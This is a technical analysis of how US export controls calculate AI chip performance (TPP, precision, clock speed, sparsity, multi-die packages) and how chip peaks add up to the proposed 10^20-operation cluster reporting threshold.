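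**Bit length** is the length of the longest number that goes into the multiplication. In D = A × B + C, only A and B matter. When the H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers, it adds up the products in a 16-bit or 32-bit format to avoid rounding errors, but the bit length is still 8. If a chip multiplied a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one, the bit length would be 16.

The TF32 format occupies 32 bits in memory, but the tensor cores use only 19 of them. The H100's TPP in this format is about 15,800 with a bit length of 32 and about 9,400 with a bit length of 19. The choice does not affect the chip's final TPP, because the chip already reaches 15,800 at 16 bits.

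**Processing units.** The exporter calculates a TPP for each unit and adds them together. The H100's 132 processors are identical and contribute about 120 each, which gives the usual figure of 15,800. BIS did not define "processing unit" in the notes, so it is less clear whether to count the arithmetic circuits outside the tensor cores. The usual figure leaves them out, as does Nvidia's headline peak. In Nvidia's early estimates, these circuits could perform another 120 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Including them would raise the score by 1,920, to about 17,700. This matters little for the H100, but an extra 12 per cent could take a smaller chip over a threshold.

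**Several precisions.** If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest TPP.

**Maximum value.** The exporter must calculate MacTOPS at the "maximum value theoretically possible", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assumes this is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure". The word "annual" is almost certainly a misprint for "a manual", since BIS used "manual or brochure" in its guidance on supercomputers. BIS reprinted the notes in February 2025, and its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the same misprint.

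The assumption makes it hard for a manufacturer to advertise one speed to customers and declare a lower one to the government. It also means that a buyer or reseller doesn't have to derive the peak from the hardware. Under a strict reading, Nvidia's early claim of 1,000 trillion could still apply to the H100, which would make its TPP 16,000. BIS has not addressed what happens when a manufacturer corrects a figure, but Nvidia said from the start that this one might change, which is a good reason to use the later figure.

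**Sparsity.** If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, the TPP is the value for dense ones.

The export-control entry for AI chips, 3A090, uses TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The thresholds are:

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph of 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a |
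| 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 | b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 | b |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the list whatever its size. The entry covers a chip below 4,800 only if its maker designs or markets it for data centres, so a gaming card with a TPP of 3,000 is not covered. BIS gave the example of a chip that reaches exactly 4,800 by performing 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

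The A100 is just over that threshold, with a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100's TPP is 15,800, more than three times the threshold, so none of the uncertainties above could change its classification. They could matter under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, which set a limit of 21,000 TPP for the more lenient review of exports to China. The H100 is below that limit, but it would be well above it if an exporter calculated TPP from the sparse peak.

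### Precision

Precision usually doesn't affect TPP, because multiplying by bit length cancels the speed a typical chip gains from shorter numbers.

The 10^20 clause has no such adjustment and doesn't specify a precision, so the result for any AI chip depends on which row of the datasheet the owner picks.

Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at roughly 2,500 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Halving the number of bits normally doubles the speed, but going from 8 bits to 4 triples it.

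| Chip and precision | Dense peak (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 16 bits | 989 | 15,800 | 101,000 |
| H100 SXM, 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,800 | 50,500 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 16 bits | 2,500 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8 bits | 5,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4 bits | 15,000 | 60,000 | 6,700 |

For Blackwell Ultra, even the TPP depends on precision, because halving the bit length from 8 to 4 triples the chip's speed rather than doubling it. The exporter must use the highest value, 60,000. A smaller chip with the same proportions could cross the main threshold on its 4-bit speed alone. If it performed 280 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 560 trillion at 8 bits and 1,680 trillion at 4 bits, its TPP would be 4,480 at 16 and 8 bits but 6,720 at 4 bits, so it would be on the list.

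The effect on the 10^20 clause is much larger. A company with 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips would have a peak of 1.5 × 10^20 at 4 bits and would have to report. Its peak would be 5 × 10^19 at 8 bits, which is half the threshold, and a quarter of the threshold at 16 bits. BIS told exporters to use the highest result for TPP, but it gave cluster owners no such instruction.

The words "for AI training" narrow the choice somewhat. An owner could hardly argue that they exclude 8-bit arithmetic, since Nvidia wrote in its H100 white paper that it added the 8-bit format to speed up both training and running finished models. The 4-bit case is less clear. Companies use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models, but in 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter language model largely in a 4-bit format. The 4-bit format now arguably qualifies if "for AI training" means any precision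 in which someone can train a model, but probably not if it means the precision that most training runs use.

An owner who had to apply the 2024 wording could start by calculating the cluster's peak at every precision its chips support. If all the results fall on the same side of 10^20, the choice of precision doesn't affect whether the cluster must be reported. If they don't, it would be safer to report the cluster and state the precision used for each figure. Stating the precision would also let the government compare the declaration with others.

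BIS has left the bit length out of another control, entry 3A991, which covers less sensitive chips. The entry includes any chip that can perform 8 trillion operations per second or more, a speed BIS defined as 2 × MacTOPS. The omission matters less there because the threshold is so low that any chip made for AI in a data centre will reach it at every precision.

BIS's newest rule applies the weighted measure to a whole data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives certain companies, including those headquartered in China, access to a significant volume of computing power. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports a threshold of 12 million TPP. If a data centre's score is the sum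 of its chips' scores, this is about 760 H100s at either 16 or 8 bits, or 200 Blackwell Ultras. The owner does not need to decide which precision counts, because the formula requires the highest score.

### Which clock to use

Manufacturers usually publish a base clock, which the chip should always be able to hold, and a higher boost clock, which it reaches when power and temperature allow. BIS mentions neither in the TPP notes, but the phrase "maximum value theoretically possible" suggests the boost clock, as does "theoretical maximum" in the 10^20 clause. Slowing down under a heavy load lowers a chip's achieved throughput but doesn't change its theoretical peak.

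The A100 scores 4,992 at its boost clock of 1.41 GHz. A clock only about 4 per cent lower would put it below the 4,800 threshold, so an exporter allowed to use a typical running speed could probably have taken it out of the main category.

Manufacturers do not always use the boost clock themselves. HMC Tech lists the H100 PCIe card with a base clock of 1.06 GHz and a boost clock of 1.75 GHz. The card has 114 processors, so the hardware formula gives these results at 16 bits:

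| Clock | Dense peak (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.06 GHz | 495 | 7,900 |
| Implied by Nvidia's published peak, 1.62 GHz | 756 | 12,100 |
| Boost, 1.75 GHz | 817 | 13,100 |

Nvidia evidently calculated its published matrix speed using a clock between the two, perhaps because matrix multiplication draws more power than other work. The SXM version shows the same pattern, with 1.83 GHz for matrices and 1.98 GHz for ordinary arithmetic.

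This creates a small conflict within the TPP notes. The hardware's theoretical maximum is 817 trillion, but the highest value the manufacturer claims is 756 trillion. The more natural reading is that exporters should use the manufacturer's figure, because BIS told them to assume it is the maximum. Otherwise every exporter would have to research clock speeds, and BIS rewrote the notes to avoid that kind of difficulty. If a control threshold fell between the two figures, the exporter would be wise to ask BIS before shipping the chip.

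A manufacturer might also list a lower clock speed on a datasheet to bring a chip under a limit. The January 2026 rule makes this harder for companies that want the more lenient review. They must state the chip's power consumption at its maximum TPP and explain any change to the model's specifications since launch.

### Disabled processors

The H100's full design has 144 processors, but the SXM version uses only 132 and the PCIe version 114. Chip makers commonly include spare units and switch off faulty ones, because very few large chips are made without a defect. Calculating from the full design would give the SXM version a peak of 1,079 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 17,300, both 9 per cent too high.

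Nvidia counts only the working processors in its published peaks. A rule about theoretical capability should presumably do the same, as long as the customer cannot switch the others back on. If a manufacturer disabled half of a chip's processors in software but left customers a way to restore them, all of the processors would still count. BIS applied this principle to locked supercomputers in 2006, but the TPP notes have no equivalent provision, so extending it to AI chips is an inference.

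### Several dies in one package

A die is a single piece of silicon. Blackwell Ultra has two large dies in one package that work together as one chip. If each die counted separately, a manufacturer could stay under 4,800 by joining two dies with a TPP of 3,000 each, even though together they have a TPP of 6,000.

The text of the controls suggests that the dies in a package should be counted together. The exporter must add up all the processing units on the "integrated circuit", and the examples of integrated circuits in the control list include multichip ones. When calculating performance density, the exporter also includes the area of all the advanced logic dies, which would make little sense if a chip could have only one. But BIS has not always used the term "integrated circuit" consistently. Its separate control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors,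 refers to "co-packaged integrated circuits", which suggests that each part in a package is a separate circuit.

Two packaged chips on one board each have their own TPP. BIS controls the board or server through another entry if it contains a listed chip.

Packaging also matters to contract manufacturers, which make chips that other companies design and may not know the chips' true peak. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told these manufacturers to presume that any advanced logic chip is a listed data-centre chip. Under the text that BIS reprinted that February, a manufacturer could overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other statement of the TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS trusted. The manufacturer or an approved packaging company could instead confirm that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS allowed them to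 estimate this count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the production process can fit into a square millimetre. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, far over the limit.

The transistor count substitutes for the peak when nobody can vouch for the datasheet. It doesn't measure speed, but the manufacturer can determine it without the designer's help. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

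### Programmable chips

The hardware formula assumes that a chip's arithmetic units are fixed, but the number of multipliers in a programmable chip depends on the design the customer loads onto it. BIS lists these chips among those 3A090 covers but gives no special method for them.

In practice, people count the ready-made multiplier blocks that most of these chips contain. On the support forum of Altera, a maker of programmable chips, the contributor ShengN_altera worked through a model called the AGF027. It has 8,528 such blocks, which can run at up to 0.75 GHz:

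8,528 × 0.75 billion × 2 ≈ 12.8 trillion operations per second at 32 bits

At 16 bits, the figure doubles to 25.6 trillion. The TPP is about 410 either way, roughly a quarter of the lowest threshold in 3A090.

The same post contains a second formula for peak speed that omits the factor of 2 and would give 6.4 trillion for the 32-bit case. An exporter must use the formula that includes this factor.

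Unlike with an ordinary chip, a customer could build additional multipliers from the general-purpose circuits around the ready-made blocks, so the result of this method is not strictly the maximum possible. However, a large design often cannot run at the highest clock rate that a single block supports. Neither effect is likely to matter for a chip as far below the thresholds as the AGF027. For a larger chip close to 1,600, the manufacturer's published peak is the best available figure, and BIS's assumption in favour of the highest claim gives the exporter a reason to rely on it.

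## Why sparsity is left out

Half of the operations counted in the H100's advertised 16-bit speed are operations on zeros, which the chip skips. It can skip them only when the zeros follow a regular pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity.

### How 2:4 sparsity works

*SpenseGPT* (2026), a paper on shrinking language models, defines a matrix as following the pattern if at least two values in each group of four consecutive values are zero. The table shows two rows of weights, the numbers a model learns during training, as they go through the process.

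| Stage | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 6, −1, 2, −7 | 3, 8, −5, 1 |
| After pruning | 6, 0, 0, −7 | 0, 8, −5, 0 |
| Stored values | 6, −7 | 8, −5 |
| Stored positions, counting from 0 | 0 and 3 (binary 00 and 11) | 1 and 2 (binary 01 and 10) |

1. **Pruning.** Software sets the two smallest values in each group of four to zero, ignoring minus signs.
2. **Compression.** It stores only the two remaining values, with a two-bit index for each that records its position in the group. With 16-bit weights, a group takes up 36 bits instead of 64.
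3. **Multiplication.** Suppose the model has to multiply each row by the inputs 2, 3, 1 and 4. For row 1, the chip reads the index bits, picks out the first and last inputs, and calculates 6 × 2 + (−7) × 4 = −16. It never fetches the other two inputs for multiplication.

A circuit that completes two multiply-accumulates per cycle needs two cycles for an uncompressed row and one for a compressed row. In that one cycle it performs four operations, but the manufacturer counts eight, as if the circuit had also multiplied the two zeros that compression removed, so the advertised rate doubles. Glenn K. Lockwood also notes in *peak FLOPS* that the H100 does no more arithmetic in sparse mode than in dense mode.

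Pruning also changes the answer. Row 1 gives −16, close to the −17 it would have given with its original weights, but row 2 gives 19 instead of 29, which is about a third too low. Developers usually have to train a pruned model further to repair errors like this.

The chip skips multiplications only when at least two of every four values in a row are zero, so it still performs all four for a row such as 0, 5, 3, 2. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chip can exploit zeros in only one of the two matrices it multiplies.

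Nvidia introduced this hardware with the A100 generation of chips, and Mishra and colleagues described it in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021). AMD and Meta have also built support for the pattern into their own chips. Developers have mostly used the hardware to run models faster, pruning them after training.

### The official wording

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has excluded sparsity since it began to control AI chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it told exporters to use the dense value for any chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices. When BIS introduced TPP in 2023, it kept this rule in Technical Note 3, under which TPP values are "the values for processing of dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)". The 2024 cluster proposal also ends with "without sparsity", so BIS probably took the phrase from its chip controls.

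None of the three provisions explains why sparsity is left out. BIS did not mention sparsity in 2023 when it answered companies that had found the performance calculation unclear. In a public briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the official then in charge of export administration at BIS gave the threshold as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, without specifying dense or sparse (Kendler, 2022).

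BIS had to address sparsity somehow, because both chip rules make exporters use the manufacturer's highest claimed speed, which for most recent Nvidia chips is the sparse peak. Without a separate note on dense matrices, exporters would have had to use that figure.

BIS could have used the sparse peak and doubled its thresholds, and most Nvidia chips would have ended up in the same categories. The choice between dense and sparse peaks mainly affects how chips compare with each other. Under a sparse measure, a chip that supports 2:4 sparsity would score twice as high as one with the same arithmetic units but no such support.

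The reasons for leaving out sparsity are inferred. The likely ones are that the gain from sparsity depends on the user's model, that manufacturers' sparse figures are hard to compare, and that most training does not use sparse matrices.

### How much sparsity speeds up real work

A dense peak is a property of the hardware. The chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) explains that it reflects the number of multiply-accumulate units available at a given precision. A chip's owner can reach the sparse peak only by changing the AI model, and even then the measured gain varies widely.

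The speedup from sparsity depends partly on the size of the job. *SpenseGPT* compares sparse and dense multiplication on Nvidia's B200 chip, using the matrices of a language model with 32 billion parameters (weights). With large batches of input, the sparse version ran up to twice as fast. With small batches it gained little and was sometimes slower, because preparing and managing the compressed data took more time than skipping multiplications saved.

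*Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports worse results for AMD's hardware. The MI300A has circuits for 2:4 sparsity that could in theory double throughput, but the median gain across 43 test cases was only 6 per cent. Sparsity was clearly faster in about 20 cases and clearly slower in about 10, with no clear difference in the rest. These figures apply when software compresses the weights once and reuses them. When it had to compress them for every multiplication, the dense version was faster in all 43 cases.

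In the same tests, pruning a model without retraining it raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.39 to 231. Applying the pruning pattern supplied by AMD's software to every layer raised it to 10,418, which means the model's output was close to random.

Sparsity works better when developers retrain the model. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) covers versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on several Nvidia chips. A pruned and retrained version's score on a school mathematics test was not significantly different from the original's. At 8 bits, sparsity made the main matrix multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast when the chip was processing a prompt. At 4 bits on a Blackwell chip, it made them 1.4 times as fast. The whole system sped up less because sparsity does not speed up the other parts of the model.

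The gain from sparsity depends on the pattern. In the 6:8 pattern, two of every eight weights are zero, so a chip can skip a quarter of the multiplications. *SlideSparse* (2026) describes software that runs this pattern on ordinary 2:4 hardware by splitting each group of eight weights into overlapping groups of four. One 7-billion-parameter model ran 1.33 times as fast, the speedup expected from skipping a quarter of the work. Another model, pruned without retraining, kept 95 per cent of its accuracy.

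Madhyastha and colleagues used a pattern called Venom, which removes most of a matrix's columns and then applies 2:4 pruning to the rest. When around 90 per cent or more of the values were zero, multiplications ran up to seven times as fast as dense ones. If a rule counts skipped operations, the advertised sparse peak is therefore not an upper limit, because a chip can exceed it several times over by skipping more of them. The rate at which a chip actually performs operations can never exceed its dense peak.

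Sparse figures also make it harder to compare chips from different manufacturers. At 16 bits, the dense peak of Nvidia's H200 is 989 trillion operations per second, well below the roughly 1,307 trillion of AMD's MI325X. But Nvidia's datasheet lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion, with sparsity, which makes it look about 50 per cent faster than the MI325X when compared with AMD's dense figure. The ratio of sparse to dense throughput differs from chip to chip. It is two for the H100, 1.33 for Blackwell Ultra at 4 bits, and one for AMD's older MI250X, which has no circuits for 2:4 sparsity.

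### Training with sparse matrices

Sparsity is harder to use in training than in a finished model because the weights change at every step. Software must repeatedly decide which values to drop, and a weight that crosses the cut-off can jump between zero and its full value, which disrupts training.

One remedy is soft-thresholding. Software finds the second-smallest value in each group of four, ignoring signs, and moves every value that far towards zero, stopping at zero. In row 1 of the earlier example, 6, −1, 2, −7 becomes 4, 0, 0, −5. As a weight's size passes the cut-off, its new value grows smoothly from zero.

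Another approach keeps the weights and drops activations, the intermediate values a model calculates as it processes text. Some models use a function that sets every negative activation to zero and squares the rest. More than 90 per cent of the function's outputs are zero, so forcing them into the 2:4 pattern removes little information.

Haziza, Chou and colleagues tested this in *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025), using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 63 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The final error score was 2.652, compared with 2.651 for the same design trained without sparsity. They emulated the sparsity, so the run tested quality but not speed. In separate tests, the sparse multiplications were up to 1.3 times as fast as dense ones. The method was fragile. When the researchers left out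 a step that reordered the rows of data, the score worsened to 2.919, and another small change made training fail after about 42,000 steps.

Madhyastha and colleagues, at Meta, went further and made all six matrix multiplications in the feed-forward network sparse. This network transforms each token separately and accounts for a large share of a language model's arithmetic. They used 2:4 sparsity for the weights and Venom for the activations. They trained each model with sparse steps first, then with ordinary dense steps to recover its quality.

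| Model | Sparse and dense steps | Final error, dense baseline and sparse recipe | Average test score, dense baseline and sparse recipe | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30,000 and 30,000 | 2.758 and 2.755 | 0.527 and 0.527 | 1.35 |
| 7 billion parameters | 10,000 and 38,000 | 1.863 and 1.866 | 0.651 and 0.652 | 1.39 |

The sparse recipe matched the dense baseline on quality in both cases. The speed-ups are weaker evidence, because the researchers estimated them from tests of individual multiplications and did not time the full runs. The estimates are also slightly lower than the 1.4 to 1.7 times claimed in the paper's abstract.

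The figure for the larger model does not seem to follow from the recipe. If the dense baseline also took 48,000 steps, the sparse recipe could be at most 1.26 times as fast, even if its 10,000 sparse steps took no time. With the 2.2-fold speedup that Madhyastha and colleagues estimate for each sparse step, the whole run would be 1.13 times as fast.

The dense steps were necessary. When the researchers trained the smaller model with 60,000 sparse steps and no dense ones, it did worse than the baseline on all six tests they used. Its average fell from 0.527 to 0.508. (The paper prints 0.467, but that is not the average of the six scores beside it.)

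These experiments support the view that most training is dense, but only indirectly. Madhyastha and colleagues describe their method, from February 2026, as the first to make the feed-forward network entirely sparse during training. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter run took about 5.7 × 10^20 operations, using the common estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 operations in BIS's proposed threshold. A large developer could be using sparse training privately, but these experiments give little reason to think that doubling a cluster's peak would reflect its real capacity.

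### When the dense peak would be too low

Suppose that sparse training does become common. Its effect on a whole run depends on how much of the run it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the original running time spent on multiplications that become sparse, and k is how many times as fast they become. Madhyastha and colleagues estimate that 2:4 sparsity makes each multiplication about 1.5 times as fast. For a model with 405 billion parameters, they expect the whole run to be 1.2 times as fast, so f is one half. Elsewhere, they put the feed-forward network's share at up to 80 per cent for large models.

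The last column below gives the dense peak that a cluster using sparsity would need to train a model as quickly as a cluster of 10^20 operations per second without it. The calculation assumes both clusters reach the same fraction of their peak on dense work.

| Share made sparse (f) | Gain per multiplication (k) | Speed-up of the whole run | Equivalent dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.20 | 8.3 × 10^19 |
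| 50% | 2 | 1.33 | 7.5 × 10^19 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.36 | 7.3 × 10^19 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.67 | 6.0 × 10^19 |
| 100% | 2 | 2.00 | 5.0 × 10^19 |

Even in the last row, the dense peak would exceed the rate at which most clusters complete useful work. A cluster that runs at 40 per cent of its dense peak would need a 2.5-fold speed-up to reach that peak, even if its output were counted as though every operation were dense. The 2:4 pattern alone cannot provide this, because its theoretical limit is a twofold speed-up. Venom could, but only if developers made nearly all of a run sparse and found a way to keep the model's quality.

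A regulator would probably notice a problem sooner, when only some developers used sparse training. If sparse training gave everyone a 35 per cent gain, BIS could lower its threshold by about a quarter and the dense peak would rank clusters as well as before. But if only one company had that gain, its cluster could fall below the threshold while a less capable one had to be reported. The error would be modest, because a 35 per cent gain equals about seven months of improvement in Nvidia's chips at the recent rate.

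It would be reasonable to reconsider leaving sparsity out once large training runs routinely finish about twice as fast because of it. The dense figure would then understate capacity by as much as the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic misstates it now. The experiments published so far are well short of that.

### The effect on the 21,000 TPP limit

Excluding sparsity can determine whether a chip qualifies for the more lenient review under the January 2026 rule on exports to China. The rule sets limits of 21,000 TPP and a certain memory bandwidth for that review, and the Bureau of Industry and Security names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below both.

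The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. The table compares it with the MI325X:

| Chip | Dense peak at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | TPP if calculated from the sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 31,700 |
| MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 41,800 |

Both chips are under the limit with the dense peak and far over it with the sparse peak. Since BIS named them as chips that qualify, only the dense calculation is consistent with the rule. An exporter who mistakenly used the sparse peak would expect BIS to presume denial.

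The MI325X's score is less than half a per cent below the 21,000 threshold, so even a small allowance for sparsity would disqualify it. If BIS added the 6 per cent median gain measured on the related MI300A, the score would be about 22,200.

An exporter used to Nvidia's datasheets might also make the opposite mistake and halve a figure that is already dense. This would give the MI325X a TPP of about 10,500. The error would not change that chip's treatment, but it could change the treatment of a faster one. A chip with a dense peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 32,000. If the exporter halved that, the chip would score 16,000 and appear to qualify for the more lenient review.

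### Sparsity and the operations in a training run

Sparsity can also reduce the number of operations in a training run. The Federal Register notice includes "without sparsity" only in the cluster test, so skipped operations presumably do not count towards the 10^26 threshold for training runs.

Suppose a run would take 1.3 × 10^26 operations if every matrix were dense, but half of those operations belong to multiplications that use the 2:4 pattern. The chips would skip a quarter of the total and perform 9.75 × 10^25 operations, which is just below the threshold, although the resulting model might be as good as one from the dense run. BIS did not address this case, so a cautious developer would give both totals.

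Mixture-of-experts models have a much larger effect. Parts of these models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

Take a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives two very different totals:

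| Parameters counted | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Those used for each token | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) | 6 × 10^24 |

The second total is correct because the cluster performs no operations for the experts that a token skips. That total is below both BIS's proposed threshold of 10^26 and the EU's threshold of 10^25. Multiplying by all the parameters would wrongly put the run above both.

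People often call mixture-of-experts models "sparse", but the word has a different meaning in the cluster test. The chip multiplies each chosen expert's weights as an ordinary dense matrix, and its 2:4 hardware helps only if the developer also prunes the experts' weights. The dense peak is therefore the relevant one for these models too. An owner could not use the words "without sparsity" to exclude a cluster that trains them, or to claim a lower capacity because each token uses only a twentieth of the parameters.

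This also means the two tests can diverge. Developers who switch from ordinary models to mixtures of experts can train larger models without increasing the operations in a run. The cluster's theoretical peak is the same for either design.

### Chips that compress data as they run

With 2:4 sparsity, the developer has to put zeros in the right places before the chip can skip them. A chip could instead detect zeros in the data as it arrives. This would be useful for activations, because their zeros change with every input. Madhyastha and colleagues point out that existing hardware cannot skip zeros in arbitrary positions.

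Nvidia lists two 4-bit peaks for its Rubin chip, announced in January 2026. The chip's peak is 50,000 trillion operations per second for running finished models and 35,000 trillion for training. Nvidia also advertises circuits for what it calls adaptive compression. If the higher peak depends on how much the chip can compress the data, it resembles a sparse peak, even though the developer has not pruned anything.

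It is unclear whether the dense-matrix note covers this. An exporter seeking the lower score could argue that a matrix with no zeros would run at the lower rate, so that rate is the value for dense matrices. Someone favouring the higher score could reply that software sends the chip an ordinary, unpruned matrix, and that BIS tells exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims. The first argument is better if the gain comes from skipping zeros. The second is better if the gain comes from something other than sparsity, such as storing numbers more compactly. The TPP notes do not mention compression.

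The answer doesn't affect export licensing for Rubin itself. Its TPP at 4 bits would be 140,000 or 200,000, and both are far above every threshold for a single chip. The answer could matter under the November 2026 rule on data centres, which reportedly has a limit of 12 million TPP. A site would reach that limit with 60 chips at the higher score or 86 at the lower one.

The proposed cluster test is worded more clearly, because it specifies the theoretical maximum "for AI training". Nvidia labels the 35,000 trillion figure as the training figure, so an owner would have good grounds to use it even if compression did not count as sparsity. A cluster of 2,500 Rubin chips would then have a 4-bit peak of 8.75 × 10^19, below the threshold. With the higher figure, the peak would be 1.25 × 10^20, and the owner would have to report the cluster.

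## Adding chips up to a cluster

To calculate a cluster's peak, an owner first decides which machines belong to it and then adds up the peaks of their chips. US rules differ on which machines count as part of a cluster, so the same installation can be one large cluster under one rule and several small ones under another.

### Which machines belong together

Suppose a company has three buildings, A, B and C, each with about 40,000 H100s and a dense 16-bit peak of 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A 400 Gbit/s cable joins A to B and another joins B to C, but nothing joins A to C directly.

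Under BIS's 2024 proposal, A and C are "transitively connected" through B, so the three buildings form one cluster with a peak of 1.2 × 10^20, and the company would have to report it. If the company replaced the cable between B and C with a 200 Gbit/s one, A and B would form a cluster of 8 × 10^19 and C would stand alone at 4 × 10^19. Neither would be reportable, although the company would own the same chips.

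If each building was its own data centre, the company had three clusters below the threshold under Executive Order 14110's single-data-centre condition, no matter how fast the cables were. BIS dropped that condition, which also closed an easy way around the test. A company that spread its chips over several buildings would now have to slow the links between them to stay under the threshold, which would make it harder to train one model across all the buildings.

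The proposal has no explicit limit on distance either, so two sites in different states could be one cluster if the fibre joining them was fast enough and counted as "data center networking".

BIS set the speed at 300 Gbit/s but did not specify where to measure it. A typical server with eight A100 chips has eight network ports of 200 Gbit/s each. No single port is fast enough, but together they carry 1,600 Gbit/s. It is more natural to read the rule as requiring each link to exceed 300 Gbit/s, because engineers usually describe a network by the speed of its ports. An owner would need about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, so the ambiguity is most likely to matter when a company connects an old hall of A100s to a hall of newer chips.

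The test also doesn't account for how many machines share a link. If 5,000 servers in one hall are connected to 5,000 in another by ten 400 Gbit/s cables, each server gets less than 1 Gbit/s when they all send data at once. Training one model across the two halls would be difficult, but they would still count as one cluster.

### The supercomputer definition

US export controls have separately defined "supercomputer" since October 2022, and BIS uses the definition to restrict exports for such machines in China. It covers systems with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second.

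This definition specifies the precision, which the cluster proposal does not. An H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second at both 64 and 32 bits, so about 1,500 of them reach the 64-bit limit and 3,000 reach the 32-bit limit. The definition leaves unclear whether the chip's much faster TF32 format counts as 32-bit arithmetic. With TF32, 400 H100s would reach 200 petaflops, but the format uses only 19 of its 32 bits, so it probably does not count.

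The definition uses a space limit instead of a network test. A volume of 41,600 cubic feet holds about 400 racks that are 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high. With 32 H100s in each rack, 1,500 chips fill only 47 racks. An owner who spaced the racks out to avoid the definition would have to leave almost nine-tenths of the hall empty.

Each of the three buildings in the earlier example would almost certainly contain a supercomputer, whether or not it was cabled to the others. The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. If fast fibre joined 110 small sites with 1,000 H100s each, they could be a single cluster under the 2024 proposal, with a peak of 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second. They would not count as a supercomputer, because no single site has enough chips and the sites are too far apart to fit into the permitted space together.

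### Adding the peaks

Once the boundary is settled, the calculation is:

cluster peak = (number of chips of type 1 × their dense peak) + (number of type 2 × their dense peak) + …

The old CTP formula reduced the score of processors that had slow connections to each other. The proposed cluster test instead counts a machine in full if its link is fast enough and excludes it otherwise.

Many clusters contain more than one generation of chip. The table shows the peak throughput, in operations per second, of a cluster with 40,000 H100s and 20,000 Blackwell Ultras.

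| Precision | H100s | Blackwell Ultras | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4.0 × 10^19 | 5.0 × 10^19 | 9.0 × 10^19 |
| 8 bits | 7.9 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Each chip's fastest | 7.9 × 10^19 (8 bits) | 3.0 × 10^20 (4 bits) | 3.8 × 10^20 |

The last row mixes precisions because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. The mixed total is the most literal reading of "theoretical maximum", but a total at one precision is easier to compare with other clusters and closer to how a developer would describe a single training job. BIS did not choose between them, so an owner should show the count and the peak for each type of chip so that anyone can work out the other totals.

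The servers' general-purpose processors also perform arithmetic. Two AMD EPYC 9965 processors have a combined 64-bit peak of about 36 trillion operations per second. Even if they were four times as fast at 16 bits, they would add less than 2 per cent to the peak of a server with eight H100s. An owner can usually ignore them unless the total is just below a threshold.

### How many chips reach 10^20

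The number of chips that reach the proposed threshold depends on both precision and sparsity:

| Convention | H100s needed | Blackwell Ultras needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16 bits | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| Sparse, 16 bits | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| Dense, 8 bits | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| Sparse, 8 bits | 25,300 | 10,000 |
| Dense, 4 bits | not supported | 6,700 |
| Sparse, 4 bits | not supported | 5,000 |

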